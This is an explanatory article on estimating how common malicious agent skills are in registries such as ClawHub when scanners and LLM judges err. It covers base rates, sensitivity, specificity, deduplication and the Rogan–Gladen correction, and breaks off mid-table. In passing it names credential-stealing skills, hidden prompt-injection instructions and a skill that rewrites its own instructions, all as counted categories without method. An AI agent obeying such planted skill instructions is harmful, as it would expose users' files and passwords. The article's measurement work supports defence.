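# Estimating how common misbehaviour is in AI ecosystems when every detector makes errors

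## What a reported rate of misbehaviour measures

Prevalence is the share of a population that has some property at a given time, such as the share of a country's cattle that carry tuberculosis. Epidemiologists usually have to estimate it with a test that misses some infected animals and flags some healthy ones. AI researchers face the same problem when they estimate how common misbehaviour is among AI agents, among the add-ons that agents install and in the text that chatbots write. There is too much material for people to read, so automated tools do most of the counting, and they make errors too.

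An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts on a user's behalf, for instance by running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that tells an agent how to do a task. Its core is a text file named SKILL.md. When a skill's description fits the task, the agent loads the full text and works from it, often with the same access to files and passwords as the user.

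Users find skills in public catalogues called registries. One of the largest is ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, publishing is open, subject to automated checks and moderation, and each listing shows its owner, version history, download counts and scan status. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 65,175 ClawHub listings on 22 June 2026.

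The scan status comes from software. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes three scanners whose results ClawHub held for nearly every skill in May 2026. VirusTotal combines results from about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services. A static analyser searches text and code for dangerous patterns, such as exposed passwords. SkillSpector, from the chip company Nvidia, uses fixed rules and a language model to assess how much authority a skill requests and whether it discloses what it does. ClawHub's own review system, ClawScan, then uses a language model to review these results alongside other information about the skill and give a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. This model is an LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted to decide whether something shows a given behaviour. A detector is anything that labels an item as misbehaving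 or not, including scanners, LLM judges, simpler classifiers and human reviewers.

Researchers use detectors to count three things: harmful skills, misbehaving agents and harmful outputs. They count harmful skills by scanning a registry of skills. They count misbehaving agents by searching records of what agents did, or incident reports, for acts such as deleting files without permission. They count harmful outputs by checking whether each message from real use breaks a content rule.

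### Definition, unit, population and date

A statement such as "5% of skills are bad" is ambiguous unless its author specifies what counts as bad, what counts as one item, which items belong to the population, and when they were counted. Published figures for skills range from 0.16% to nearly half, and much of that variation comes from differences in these choices rather than from detector errors.

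The meaning of a reported rate depends largely on how the study uses the words "vulnerable", "suspicious" and "malicious". In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 26.1% of 31,132 skills contained at least one vulnerability. They counted code written to do harm, careless code that an attacker could exploit, and patterns that could enable harm even if nobody intended it, such as overly broad access to files. They state that their detector cannot reliably tell these apart. The 26.1% can therefore include both a skill that steals passwords and one that doesn't specify a fixed version of a software component it depends on.

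In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* defined a suspicious release as one that "needs caution or review". A minor omission can be enough for that verdict. On one verdict page, ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026), the judge marked a skill for auditing AI systems as suspicious, with medium confidence, because the skill referred to an outside threat database without explaining how it would reach it. The same page describes the skill as apparently legitimate. In the snapshot that Koc and colleagues took on 31 May 2026, 37.8% of 67,453 skills carried the suspicious verdict and 0.3% the malicious one. Counting both groups as malicious would inflate the malicious count more than a hundredfold.

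"Malicious" normally implies intent. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, required both a harmful behaviour, such as credential theft, and signs that the abuse was deliberate. They began with 98,380 skills, found suspicious patterns in 4,287 (4.4%), ran those in isolated environments, and after manual review confirmed 157 (0.16% of the total) as malicious. But even this term varies between studies. ClawHub's malicious verdict also covers tools the registry refuses to distribute because they help users abuse other services. Koc and colleagues cite a browser automation skill that advertises ways around bot detection and need not harm the person who installs it.

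A figure's description can also change when another paper repeats it. *Technical Report* (2026) reports that 36.82% of 3,984 ClawHub skills have security issues outside its critical category, and that 13.40% fall in that category. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, mentions a "36.8% malicious-skill rate" on ClawHub. The matching figures suggest, but don't prove, that a rate of security issues was misreported as a rate of malicious skills.

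A reported rate depends just as much on the unit counted. ClawHub's snapshot held 187,423 source records but only 67,478 distinct skills in their latest versions. *Context Matters* (2026) reports rates both for skills and for the code repositories that contain them, and treats a whole repository as malicious if a scanner flags any skill inside it. Counting publishers would give a different rate again, since a single actor was behind 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and their co-authors confirmed. Or suppose 1,000 chatbot conversations have twenty messages each, and twenty of the 20,000 messages are harmful. The rate per message is 0.1%. The rate per conversation is 2% if the harmful messages fall in twenty different conversations, and 0.1% if they all fall in one.

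A reported rate also depends on the study's sampling frame, which is the list of items it draws from. The 98,380 skills came from two community registries, so the frame excluded private repositories, skills that colleagues pass to each other directly, and officially curated collections. The share of listings that are malicious is also a poor guide to what users encounter. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills accounted for 46.93% of downloads. The malicious share of installations is lower than the malicious share of listings if malicious skills are mostly among the rarely downloaded ones, and higher if they are mostly among the popular ones.

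Finally, a rate should be reported with its date, because both the marketplace and its labels can change. ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days in the spring of 2026. By November, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* had replaced the labels "clean" and "suspicious" with "Pass", "Review" and "Warn", and a skill marked "Review" may still be legitimate. The share of skills labelled "suspicious" in May therefore has no exact counterpart under the newer labels.

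### From true prevalence to the share that a detector flags

Once the population, property and time are defined, the true prevalence, written π, is the share of the population that really has the property at that time. The apparent prevalence is the share that the detector flags. A study that reports what percentage of a registry a scanner flagged is reporting the apparent prevalence.

Sensitivity and specificity connect the reported rate to the true rate. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true cases that the detector flags. Specificity (Sp) is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, so 1 − Sp is the false positive rate. To measure either, a study has to establish which items are cases. The labels it treats as true are its reference standard, and a set of items with these labels, used to estimate the detector's errors, is a calibration set. The reference standard can also contain errors.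 Xiong and Zhang built theirs by having two annotators label 180 skills separately and then discuss their disagreements.

Every item is either a case or not, and the detector either flags it or does not, which gives four groups. For malicious skills, the four groups make up these shares of the whole population:

| | Malicious | Not malicious | All skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Se × π | (1 − Sp) × (1 − π) | Apparent prevalence |
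| Not flagged | (1 − Se) × π | Sp × (1 − π) | 1 − apparent prevalence |
| All skills | π | 1 − π | 1 |

The top left cell holds the true positives: a share π of skills is malicious, and the detector catches a fraction Se of them. The cell beside it holds the false positives: a share 1 − π is harmless, and the detector wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two gives the formula that Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, set out for medical and veterinary tests:

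Apparent prevalence = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

If 1% of the 10,000 skills in a registry are malicious, a scanner with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 90 of the 100 malicious skills and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The apparent prevalence is therefore 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. Nearly all of the distortion comes from the false positives, since the scanner misses only ten malicious skills. The false positives far outnumber the correct flags because even a 5% error rate adds up across 9,900 harmless skills.

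Rearranging the formula makes the pattern easier to see:

Apparent prevalence = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × π

The first term is the minimum share the scanner would flag. With 95% specificity, it would flag 5% of a registry that contained no malicious skills. The multiplier Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J, is the rate at which the flagged share rises with true prevalence. Here it is 0.85. When J is zero, the detector flags cases and non-cases equally often, so its output carries no information about prevalence.

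Detector error can raise or lower a reported rate. In this example, false positives and missed cases cancel out when a third of all skills are malicious. The scanner overstates the rate when the true share is below a third and understates it when the share is higher. For rare behaviour, the subject of most of these studies, overstatement is the usual risk unless specificity is extremely high. Recovering π from the flagged share means solving the formula for π, which requires good estimates of both error rates.

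### What a single flag is worth

A moderator with 585 flagged skills to check needs to know instead what fraction of them are malicious. This is the positive predictive value, also called precision, and it equals the true positives divided by everything the detector flagged. In the example it is 90 out of 585, or about 15%, even though most people would describe the scanner as at least 90% accurate.

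The positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate, the true prevalence in the population being tested. The same scanner would have a quite different positive predictive value in a registry where 10% of skills are malicious.

| | 1% malicious | 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills among 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Malicious and flagged | 90 | 900 |
| Harmless but flagged | 495 | 450 |
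| All flagged | 585 | 1,350 |
| Apparent prevalence | 5.85% | 13.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 67% |

With the same scanner, two flags in three are now correct. The true rate rose tenfold, but the flagged share only slightly more than doubled. When the true rate is lower, a flag is much less likely to be correct. If only 0.16% of skills were malicious (the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed in their sandbox study), fewer than three flags in a hundred would be correct.

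Lewis and Torgerson work through such a case from a British legal dispute. A farm in a district where bovine tuberculosis is rare had one positive skin test among 118 cattle, which put the herd's estimated prevalence at just under 1%. When a farm in such a district had a confirmed case, government policy was to give all its animals a second, blood-based test. This test had a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 96.5%. An animal that tested positive on it had only about a 20% chance of being infected.

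Figures of 90% and 95% are generous for the scanners now in use. Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's three scanners with human labels and measured sensitivities between 21.67% and 61.06% and specificities between 81.28% and 95.38%. Their annotators looked for any concern that warranted human review, not only malice, and the rates describe a pool of 276 skills rather than the whole registry. The results still illustrate the base-rate effect. The LLM-based scanner had a precision of 67.40% in a study where the annotators thought 69 of the 180 sampled skills deserved a flag. At a base rate of 1%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give it a precision of about 3%.

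A detector can do much better than this on rare cases, but only if it produces very few false positives. The detector in *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 of roughly 150,000 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious, a positive predictive value of about 65%. That implies a false positive rate near 0.15%, about thirty times lower than in the worked example. The reviewers checked only the flagged skills, so we don't know how many malicious ones the detector missed.

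Lewis and Torgerson warn that a test's sensitivity and specificity depend on the population being tested, and they advise considerable caution with the accuracy figures that manufacturers supply. A scanner tuned on crude password-stealers may do worse on subtle ones, and its false positive rate will rise in a registry full of legitimate security tools, because those tools also handle passwords and probe networks.

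### Selection, and why a larger sample does not help

Detector error distorts the labels on the items a study examines, but even if every label were correct, selection would still distort the set of items.

Registries tend to lose their worst entries first. ClawHub's documentation notes that skills which moderators hold, hide or block may disappear from public search. When Liu and colleagues collected data for their vulnerability study, they had to exclude 7,353 skills, or 17.3% of the initial crawl, because the repositories no longer existed. They caution that malicious skills were probably over-represented among these. In the 10,000-skill example, suppose moderators had removed 60 of the 100 malicious skills before researchers collected their data. A perfect detector would then find 40 malicious skills among 9,940, or 0.4%. That is the correct rate for the skills a user could install that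 day, but 1% of all the skills published were malicious. Selection can also inflate a rate, for example if researchers sample only skills that users have complained about.

The two distortions can act at once and in opposite directions. The imperfect scanner, run on the 9,940 remaining skills, would flag 36 malicious and 495 harmless ones, or 5.3%. That figure overstates the share of malicious skills both in the public registry and among all skills ever published. Readers also can't tell from it that most of the malicious skills were already gone.

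Large samples are often the main selling point of these studies, but they reduce only the uncertainty from random sampling. If researchers picked 10,000 skills at random from a much larger registry and the scanner flagged 5.85% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5.4% to 6.3%. With a million skills, it would narrow to between 5.80% and 5.90%. The true rate of 1% lies outside both ranges, and the larger sample only makes the wrong estimate look more precise. A bigger crawl of public listings also doesn't recover the skills that moderators have taken down.

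## Scans of skill registries: why published rates differ so widely

Several security companies scanned ClawHub within a few weeks of each other in early 2026 and arrived at very different figures. Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry and found that 341 (11.9%) were malicious, with its researcher Oren Yomtov validating every finding (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). Bitdefender reported malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed, according to Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks. On 5 February, Snyk (2026) reported that 1,467 of the 3,984 skills it scanned (36.82%) had at least one security flaw and 534 (13.4%) had a critical one. Human reviewers confirmed malicious payloads in 76.

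The 76 confirmed cases are 1.9% of the 3,984 skills Snyk scanned, but this doesn't contradict Koi's 11.9%, because Snyk's reviewers examined only hundreds of those skills. The 76 is the number they had confirmed by then, not an estimate of the total. The 13.4% is the share of skills flagged as critical, a category that covers hidden instructions, malicious code and suspicious downloads. The check for suspicious downloads alone flagged 10.9% of ClawHub skills, and it can flag a skill for fetching a file from an unfamiliar GitHub account, which honest authors also do.

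The 36.82% is broader still. It includes skills with a password left in the text and skills that read web pages or social media posts, many of which Snyk considers "benign by design". Yet Snyk called the 1,467 flawed skills "malicious payloads" in its headline. It also reported prompt injection, meaning text that hijacks an agent's instructions, in 36% of skills, although its results put prompt injection at 2.6% of ClawHub. In this announcement, Snyk counts the critical cases within the 36.82%. In its technical report, the source of the figures in the previous section, Snyk counts them separately, which would mean that about half of the skills had a flaw.

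Liu and colleagues drew the skills for both of their studies from other registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, which index skills on GitHub instead of hosting them. In their vulnerability study of December 2025, the rate depends on the stage at which one counts. Pattern rules and a set of ready-made classifiers flagged 12,847 of 31,132 skills, or 41.3%. A language model then reviewed these candidates and kept 8,126, which gives the published rate of 26.1%. Only 5.2% of all skills had a high-severity pattern, the kind that the researchers thought strongly suggested malice. After accounting for measurement error and for variation when they reran the language model and reworded its prompt, they put the true rate between 23% and 30%.

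A month later, Liu and colleagues crawled the same two registries for their sandbox study and confirmed 0.16% of skills as malicious, about one thirtieth of the earlier 5.2%. The registries had grown in between, but most of the gap probably comes from the stricter standard of proof. The first study counted any skill with a high-severity pattern in its text or code. The second counted a skill only if it also behaved suspiciously when run, which 762 did, and two reviewers agreed that it was malicious. The researchers describe their 157 confirmed cases as a lower bound.

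The largest count comes from the antivirus company ESET, whose *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026) covers about 900,000 skills from March to May 2026. ESET considered 25,000 of them suspicious (2.8%) and over 3,000 malicious (0.3%). The malicious group includes tools for simulating attacks on company networks, which security teams also use legitimately. Both shares fell as ESET scanned more skills. At the start of the period, it had scanned 60,000 skills and considered about 10,000 suspicious (17%) and about 600 malicious (1%). ESET does not list the repositories it scanned or explain how it chose them. It may have begun with riskier sources, or the later additions may have come from large and mostly harmless collections. Applying the early suspicious share to all 900,000 skills would have overstated the number of suspicious skills sixfold.

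The cut-off point can affect the published rate as much as the detector does. The scanner in *SkillsMetric* (2026) gives each skill a risk score based on the text of its SKILL.md file. Of 138,133 skills, 1.75% reached the researchers' threshold, 17.6% scored above the lowest risk band, and 0.3% scored in the top two bands. The researchers could have published any of these figures as the share of risky skills. They treat 1.75% as a lower bound on risky content because they did not scan the scripts that come with many skills. The figure is not a lower bound on malicious skills, because most of the top-scoring skills they inspected were legitimate security tools.

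| Scan | Population | Detector | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 skills, all of ClawHub, early 2026 | Company audit, every finding validated by hand | Malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills, mainly or wholly from ClawHub, February 2026 | Rules and several models | Any flaw | 1,467 (36.8%) |
| Snyk | Same | Same | Critical flaw | 534 (13.4%) |
| Snyk | Same | Human review of some skills | Malicious payload | 76 (1.9%) |
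| Liu and colleagues, vulnerabilities | 31,132 skills, skills.rest and SkillsMP, December 2025 | Rules and classifiers, then a language model | Any vulnerability | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| Liu and colleagues, malicious skills | 98,380 skills, same registries, January 2026 | Rules and a language model, then isolated runs, then two reviewers | Harmful behaviour with signs of intent | 157 (0.16%) |
| *SkillsMetric* | 138,133 skills, SKILL.md text only | Risk score | Score at or above the threshold | 2,414 (1.75%) |
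| ESET | About 900,000 skills, "popular repositories", March to May 2026 | ESET's own systems | Suspicious | 25,000 (2.8%) |
| ESET | Same | Same | Malicious | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |

### The same registries under different scanners

These scans differ in registry, date, detector and definition all at once, so they can't show how much each difference contributes to the spread in published rates. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues ran the same detectors on two registries, so their results come closer to separating the effect of the registry from that of the detector. Around March 2026, they collected 238,180 distinct skills from GitHub and three registries, ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory.

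Holzbauer and colleagues began with the registries' own security results, in which the share of bad skills was 46.8% on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The nearly eightfold gap between ClawHub and SkillsDirectory may partly reflect the different tools each registry used. At the time, ClawHub combined VirusTotal with a language-model scanner, Skills.sh showed results from several outside companies, and SkillsDirectory applied more than fifty rules. It is also unclear what the percentages measure, since Holzbauer and colleagues describe them as shares of malicious skills in one passage and of suspicious skills in another.

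The researchers then ran two more detectors on both ClawHub and Skills.sh: the open-source Cisco Skill Scanner and their own LLM judge, built on GPT-5.3. The table gives the share of scanned skills that each detector flagged.

| Detector | ClawHub | Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's language-model scanner | 41.93% | not used |
| VirusTotal | 36.20% | not used |
| Agent Trust Hub | not used | 13.76% |
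| Snyk | not used | 7.69% |
| Socket | not used | 3.79% |
| GPT-5.3 judge | 38.8% | 27.28% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 16.74% | 14.04% |

The choice of detector changed the rate more than the choice of registry did. The highest rate from any detector is seven times the lowest on Skills.sh and two and a half times the lowest on ClawHub. When the same detector is used on both registries, the higher rate is only 1.2 times the lower for the Cisco scanner and 1.4 times for the GPT-5.3 judge. ClawHub's rate is 24 percentage points above that of Skills.sh in the registries' own figures, but 2.7 points above it with the Cisco scanner and 11.5 points with the GPT-5.3 judge.

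Those smaller gaps still don't establish that ClawHub had more malicious skills. If a detector has the same sensitivity and specificity on both registries, the gap between the flagged shares equals Youden's J times the gap between the true rates, by the formula in the previous section. Since J cannot exceed 1, the true gap must be at least as large as the flagged gap. For the GPT-5.3 judge, the malicious share on ClawHub would, under that assumption, have to be at least 11.5 points higher than on Skills.sh.

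That is hard to believe. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on a registry of more than 10,700, or less than 8%, and had already sent its original list to ClawHub for removal. More likely, the judge made more false positives on ClawHub or was detecting something broader than malice. When Holzbauer and colleagues compared a sample of flagged skills, none of them from ClawHub, with the projects around them, only 0.52% still looked suspicious.

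ClawHub skills may produce extra false positives because they contain more code. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44.1% of them, compared with 11.8% to 15.7% of skills from the other sources. Scripts give a scanner more commands, network requests and file paths to flag.

Missing verdicts add further uncertainty. VirusTotal flagged 36.20% of the 12,213 ClawHub skills for which it had a result, but the researchers had collected 16,755. The rate for the whole collection could be anywhere from 26.4%, if VirusTotal would have passed all the other skills, to 53.5%, if it would have flagged them all. Neither extreme is likely, but skills without a result may well differ from the rest, for instance if they are newer.

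### Which skills a scan can reach

Registries differ in how skills come to be listed. Authors upload their skills directly to ClawHub. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, Skills.sh adds a skill when somebody downloads it with the registry's command-line tool while usage reporting is on, so its list omits any skill, malicious or not, that nobody has downloaded this way. SkillsDirectory moderates submissions, and its low rate could reflect that moderation, its rule-based scanner, or both.

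Researchers do not obtain every skill that a registry lists. Holzbauer and colleagues could retrieve only 55,366 of the 79,735 skills listed on Skills.sh, or 69%. From SkillsDirectory they retrieved 17,611 of 32,896, mainly because they left out one collection of 13,304 skills. They also found that 21,800 skills in the registries' indexes no longer existed at the stated location. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) could download 87.4% of the 1,640,440 skills that SkillsMP listed on 6 June 2026. The others had dead links, had become private, or were unavailable for other reasons.

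If researchers retrieve a share r of the listed skills and find that a share q of those are malicious, the rate for the whole list is between r × q, if none of the missing skills are malicious, and r × q + (1 − r), if all of them are. For example, suppose a perfect detector finds that 5% of the retrieved skills are malicious. The rate for the whole list is then between 4.4% and 17% if 87.4% of the list was retrieved, and between 3.5% and 34% if 69% was. The upper limits are extreme, but malicious skills are probably over-represented among deleted ones, as discussed in the previous section.

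A scan can also include skills that the registry never listed. Holzbauer and colleagues followed links from Skills.sh to repositories and found 77,456 unlisted skills there, more than half of the 125,928 in their Skills.sh collection. The collection is useful for studying what developers write, but a rate calculated from it is not a rate for the skills users see on Skills.sh.

Filters narrow the population again. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) crawled 224,270 skills from SkillsMP and skills.rest, then dropped duplicates, skills with fewer than ten lines of text and skills not in English, which left 175,891. Liu and colleagues used much the same filters in their vulnerability study. These filters make automated analysis more consistent, but the resulting rates don't cover skills in Chinese, for example. One suspicious skill that ESET describes had a Chinese-speaking author and could rewrite its own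 instructions.

Removals affect the numerator and the denominator differently. Koi's total of 824 is cumulative, so it can include skills that ClawHub had already taken down, while 10,700 was the size the marketplace had reached. Dividing the two gives 7.7%, which is neither the share of malicious skills on the registry that day nor the share among all skills ever published. Reporting malicious skills also changes what later scans find. The registries removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, so a new crawl with a perfect detector would find none of them.

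### Duplicates, and weighting by use

The same skill often appears on several registries, because most of them point to GitHub. Adding up the registries' totals would therefore count many skills more than once. Holzbauer and colleagues retrieved 296,389 skills from four sources, and removing identical copies cut that number by about a fifth. But removing copies can distort the rate for each registry, because each shared skill is then counted under only one of them. SkillsDirectory kept all of its 17,611 skills, while Skills.sh lost 13,697. A fair comparison between registries would count a shared skill under every registry that lists it.

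Most studies recognise duplicates by computing a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of a file changes, so they miss near-copies. Dozens of the names on Koi's list consist of a common phrase such as "wallet-tracker" and a random suffix, which suggests that attackers often publish many slightly different versions of one skill. If exact copies are mostly harmless and near-copies are often malicious, removing only the exact copies raises the malicious share of the skills that remain.

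Near-copies can greatly change the published rate. Of the 341 malicious skills Koi found, 335 seemed to belong to a single campaign. Counting that campaign as one item would leave 7 malicious items among 2,523, or 0.3% instead of 11.9%. But 0.3% is too low, because harmless skills also have near-copies, and this calculation still counts those separately. *Agent Skills* (2026) documents how authors repeatedly publish skills under the same few generic names. The real overlap is probably larger, since name matching misses copies with a different title.

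Researchers disagree about how to count copies of a skill. Snyk counted a malicious skill again each time someone republished it under a new author or name. *Skills Are Not Islands* kept identical files, which made up 0.52% of its SkillsMP data, because a file can behave differently in another setting. Counting every listing makes sense for estimating what a user browsing the registry might come across, but copies should be grouped to estimate how many different attacks exist.

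Neither count measures the share of installations that are of malicious skills. Measuring that share requires weighting each skill by its number of installations. The weighted rate can differ greatly from the unweighted one because a few skills attract much of the use. In June 2026, Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular 1% of ClawHub listings had 21.36% of all downloads, while the less popular half had 18.79%. If 1% of listings were malicious, they would account for about 0.4% of downloads if typical of the less popular half, but 4.7% if typical of the most popular tenth.

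Download counts are only a stand-in for installations. Xiong and Zhang did not use ClawHub's installation counts in their analysis of which skills stay listed, because the reported data undercount installations. On Skills.sh, Holzbauer and colleagues found that at least one scanner flagged 16.16% of the 755 skills with more than 1,000 installations, compared with 19.29% of all 62,219 skills with scanner results. Flags were only slightly less common among popular skills, but these rates don't show whether malicious skills were equally common among them, since false positives probably make up most of the flags in both groups.

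### From skills to repositories

The largest jump in the Skills.sh results comes from counting repositories instead of skills. Scanners flagged 12,004 of the 62,219 skills, or 19.29%. The skills came from 8,451 repositories, of which 3,878, or 45.89%, contained at least one flagged skill. If a study counts every such repository as malicious, its headline rate more than doubles, even though the flags are the same.

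The reason is that a repository with many skills has many chances to fail. Suppose a scanner flags each skill with probability p. It passes a given skill with probability 1 − p. If the results are independent, it passes all k skills in a repository with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The repository fails in every other case, so:

Probability that a repository is flagged = 1 − (1 − p)^k

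With p = 19.29%, the chance that a repository fails is 35% for one with two skills, 66% for one with five, and 88% for one with ten. Even a scanner that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless skills would flag 63% of harmless repositories with a hundred skills each.

The same arithmetic applies when researchers run several checks on one skill and count it as bad if any check fails. Each of the registry's three scanners flagged at most 13.76% of Skills.sh skills, but 19.29% of the skills had a flag from at least one scanner. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,500 ClawHub skills, and a skill passed the first phase only if it passed every check there. Over 90% of highly popular skills failed the audit. If skills had to pass ten independent checks that each blocked a fifth of them, 89% would fail.

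Repositories on Skills.sh averaged 7.4 skills. If every repository were that size and flags were independent, the formula predicts that 79% of repositories would be flagged, but Holzbauer and colleagues found that 45.89% were. Repositories with more than 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, averaged 14.6 skills. The formula predicts that 97% of these would be flagged, but 50.76% were.

Part of this shortfall comes from uneven repository sizes. Each extra skill adds less to a repository's chance of failing than the one before, so a scan flags fewer repositories when their sizes vary than when the same skills are spread evenly. For example, two repositories with seven skills each would both have a 78% chance of failing. If one had a single skill and the other thirteen, their chances would be 19% and 94%, which average 57%.

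The other part comes from clustering: flags occur together in the same repository more often than they would if they were independent. In the extreme case, a scanner would flag either all or none of the skills in each repository. If the repositories were also equal in size, the repository rate would equal the skill rate, 19.29%. The published totals aren't enough to determine how much of the shortfall is due to clustering and how much to uneven sizes, but there is good evidence that flags cluster.

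False positives cluster within repositories because the skills in a repository tend to share an author and a style. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports a scan of one library of 163 skills for research agents. Eleven skills had a critical finding, and eight of those had a header that named a setting for a password or access key. The library's maintainers had already identified this as a systematic false positive, because the scanner's rules flag skills for reading the access key they need for their own service. One convention could therefore account for most of the critical flags. The critical rate is 6.7% when counted by skill, but a count by repository would mark the whole library as malicious.

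Malicious skills cluster too, because attackers work in bulk. Snyk traced more than 40 skills with the same structure to one user. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 (86.3%) used the same delivery method. A scanner will catch or miss nearly all of those skills depending on whether it recognises the method, so one update to its rules could dramatically change the rate it measures.

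Clustering also makes differences between registries less reliable than the number of skills suggests. In their study of malicious skills, Liu and colleagues confirmed 136 cases among 73,193 skills from SkillsMP (0.19%) and 21 among 25,187 from skills.rest (0.08%). A standard test that treated skills as independent would find this more than twofold difference statistically significant. But 85 of the 157 cases came from a single actor, and the researchers' label for that actor suggests that its skills came from SkillsMP. If so, that actor accounts for the whole difference, because without its skills the SkillsMP rate would be 0.07%, slightly lower than that of skills.rest.

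### What must match before comparing two registries

To compare two registries, researchers should run the same version of one detector on both, with the same cut-off and on the same kinds of files. Using a scanner with the same name is not enough. Around March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal had flagged 36.20% of the ClawHub skills for which it had results. In data from June, Xiong and Zhang counted 4,643 skills that VirusTotal labelled suspicious and 210 that it labelled malicious, together 7.8% of the 61,990 skills they compared. The registry had grown rapidly by then, but VirusTotal's engines or ClawHub's use of them may also have changed, or the two teams may have converted labels differently.

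The lists of skills have to match as well. Both crawls should take place at about the same time and use the same rules for deleted, unlisted and duplicate skills. The rates should use the same unit and weights, so that a share of repositories on one registry isn't compared with a share of skills or installations on another. If a few authors contribute many of the flagged skills, researchers should also report the rates without those authors' skills, and calculate the uncertainty from the number of authors or repositories instead of the number of skills.

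Even when the same scanner checks both registries, a difference in content can look like a difference in safety. Suppose a scanner flags 22% of skills with scripts and 13% of skills without them, on both ClawHub and Skills.sh. On ClawHub, 44.1% of skills contain scripts, so the scanner would flag 17% of skills there. If 14% of Skills.sh skills contain scripts, it would flag 14.3% there. These invented rates produce almost the same gap as the Cisco scanner found, 16.74% against 14.04%, even though the scanner flags each type of skill at the same rate on both registries. Researchers can check for this by comparing skills with scripts across the two registries, and separately comparing skills without them.

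The detector's error rates must also be similar on both registries. They can differ even when the software is the same, because sensitivity and specificity depend on the skills being scanned. Researchers therefore need to label a random sample of flagged and unflagged skills from each registry and estimate both separately for each registry.

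## Correcting a rate for known detector error

Researchers who know a detector's error rates can work backwards from the share it flags to the true prevalence. With p for the apparent prevalence, the formula from the first section reads:

p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × π

Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by Youden's J, which is Se + Sp − 1, gives:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

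Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978. In the 10,000-skill example, the scanner had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and it flagged 5.85% of skills. Subtracting the 5% false positive rate leaves 0.85%, and dividing by a J of 0.85 gives the true rate of 1%.

The estimator fails when J is zero, because the formula would divide by zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that it does work for a detector that performs worse than chance, provided that researchers know how much worse. They think the largest barrier to using the correction may be a lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity.

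### When the assumed specificity is slightly wrong

Suppose the researchers assume a specificity of 95%, but the scanner's true specificity on this registry is 94% or 96%. The true prevalence is still 1%.

| True specificity | Share flagged | Estimate if researchers assume 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 6.84% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 5.85% | 1.0% |
| 96% | 4.86% | −0.2% |

A one-point error in specificity moves the estimate by about 1.2 points, which is more than the true prevalence of 1%. An error in sensitivity has a much smaller effect. If the true sensitivity is 80% and the researchers assume 90%, the estimate is 0.88% instead of 1%. Specificity matters more because it applies to the 9,900 harmless skills, whereas sensitivity applies only to the 100 malicious ones.

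The corrected estimate is negative whenever the flagged share is smaller than the assumed false positive rate, and above 100% whenever the flagged share exceeds the assumed sensitivity. Either can happen by chance, because the scan and the calibration set are both samples. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which about 4% of estimates fell below 0% or above 100%. The paper also describes an Australian survey of the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* that reported only uncorrected rates. Correcting them would have given negative prevalences for two age groups.

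Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero. This truncation gives a possible rate, but it hides evidence that the assumed error rates may not apply to the population. Flor and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better not to correct until the test's accuracy is clearer. Truncation also biases averages upward. If ten teams study registries where 1% of skills are malicious and each team replaces its negative estimates with zeros, the average of their results will tend to be above 1%.

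### Why scanning more skills does not help

Researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, so both are uncertain. If they scan n skills and calibrate the scanner on m malicious and r harmless ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

Variance = [p(1 − p)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / J²

The first term comes from the scan, the second from uncertainty about sensitivity and the third from uncertainty about specificity. At a prevalence of 1%, π² is 0.0001 and (1 − π)² is 0.98, so uncertainty about sensitivity hardly matters. Dividing by J² magnifies all three terms when the detector is weak.

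Suppose the researchers draw their skills at random from a very large registry and calibrate the scanner on 100 malicious and 300 harmless skills. The table shows how much each source adds to the standard error, in percentage points. (The total is smaller than the sum because variances add, not standard errors.)

| Source of uncertainty | 10,000 skills scanned | 1,000,000 skills scanned |
|---|---|---|
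| Scan | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Sensitivity | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Specificity | 1.47 | 1.47 |
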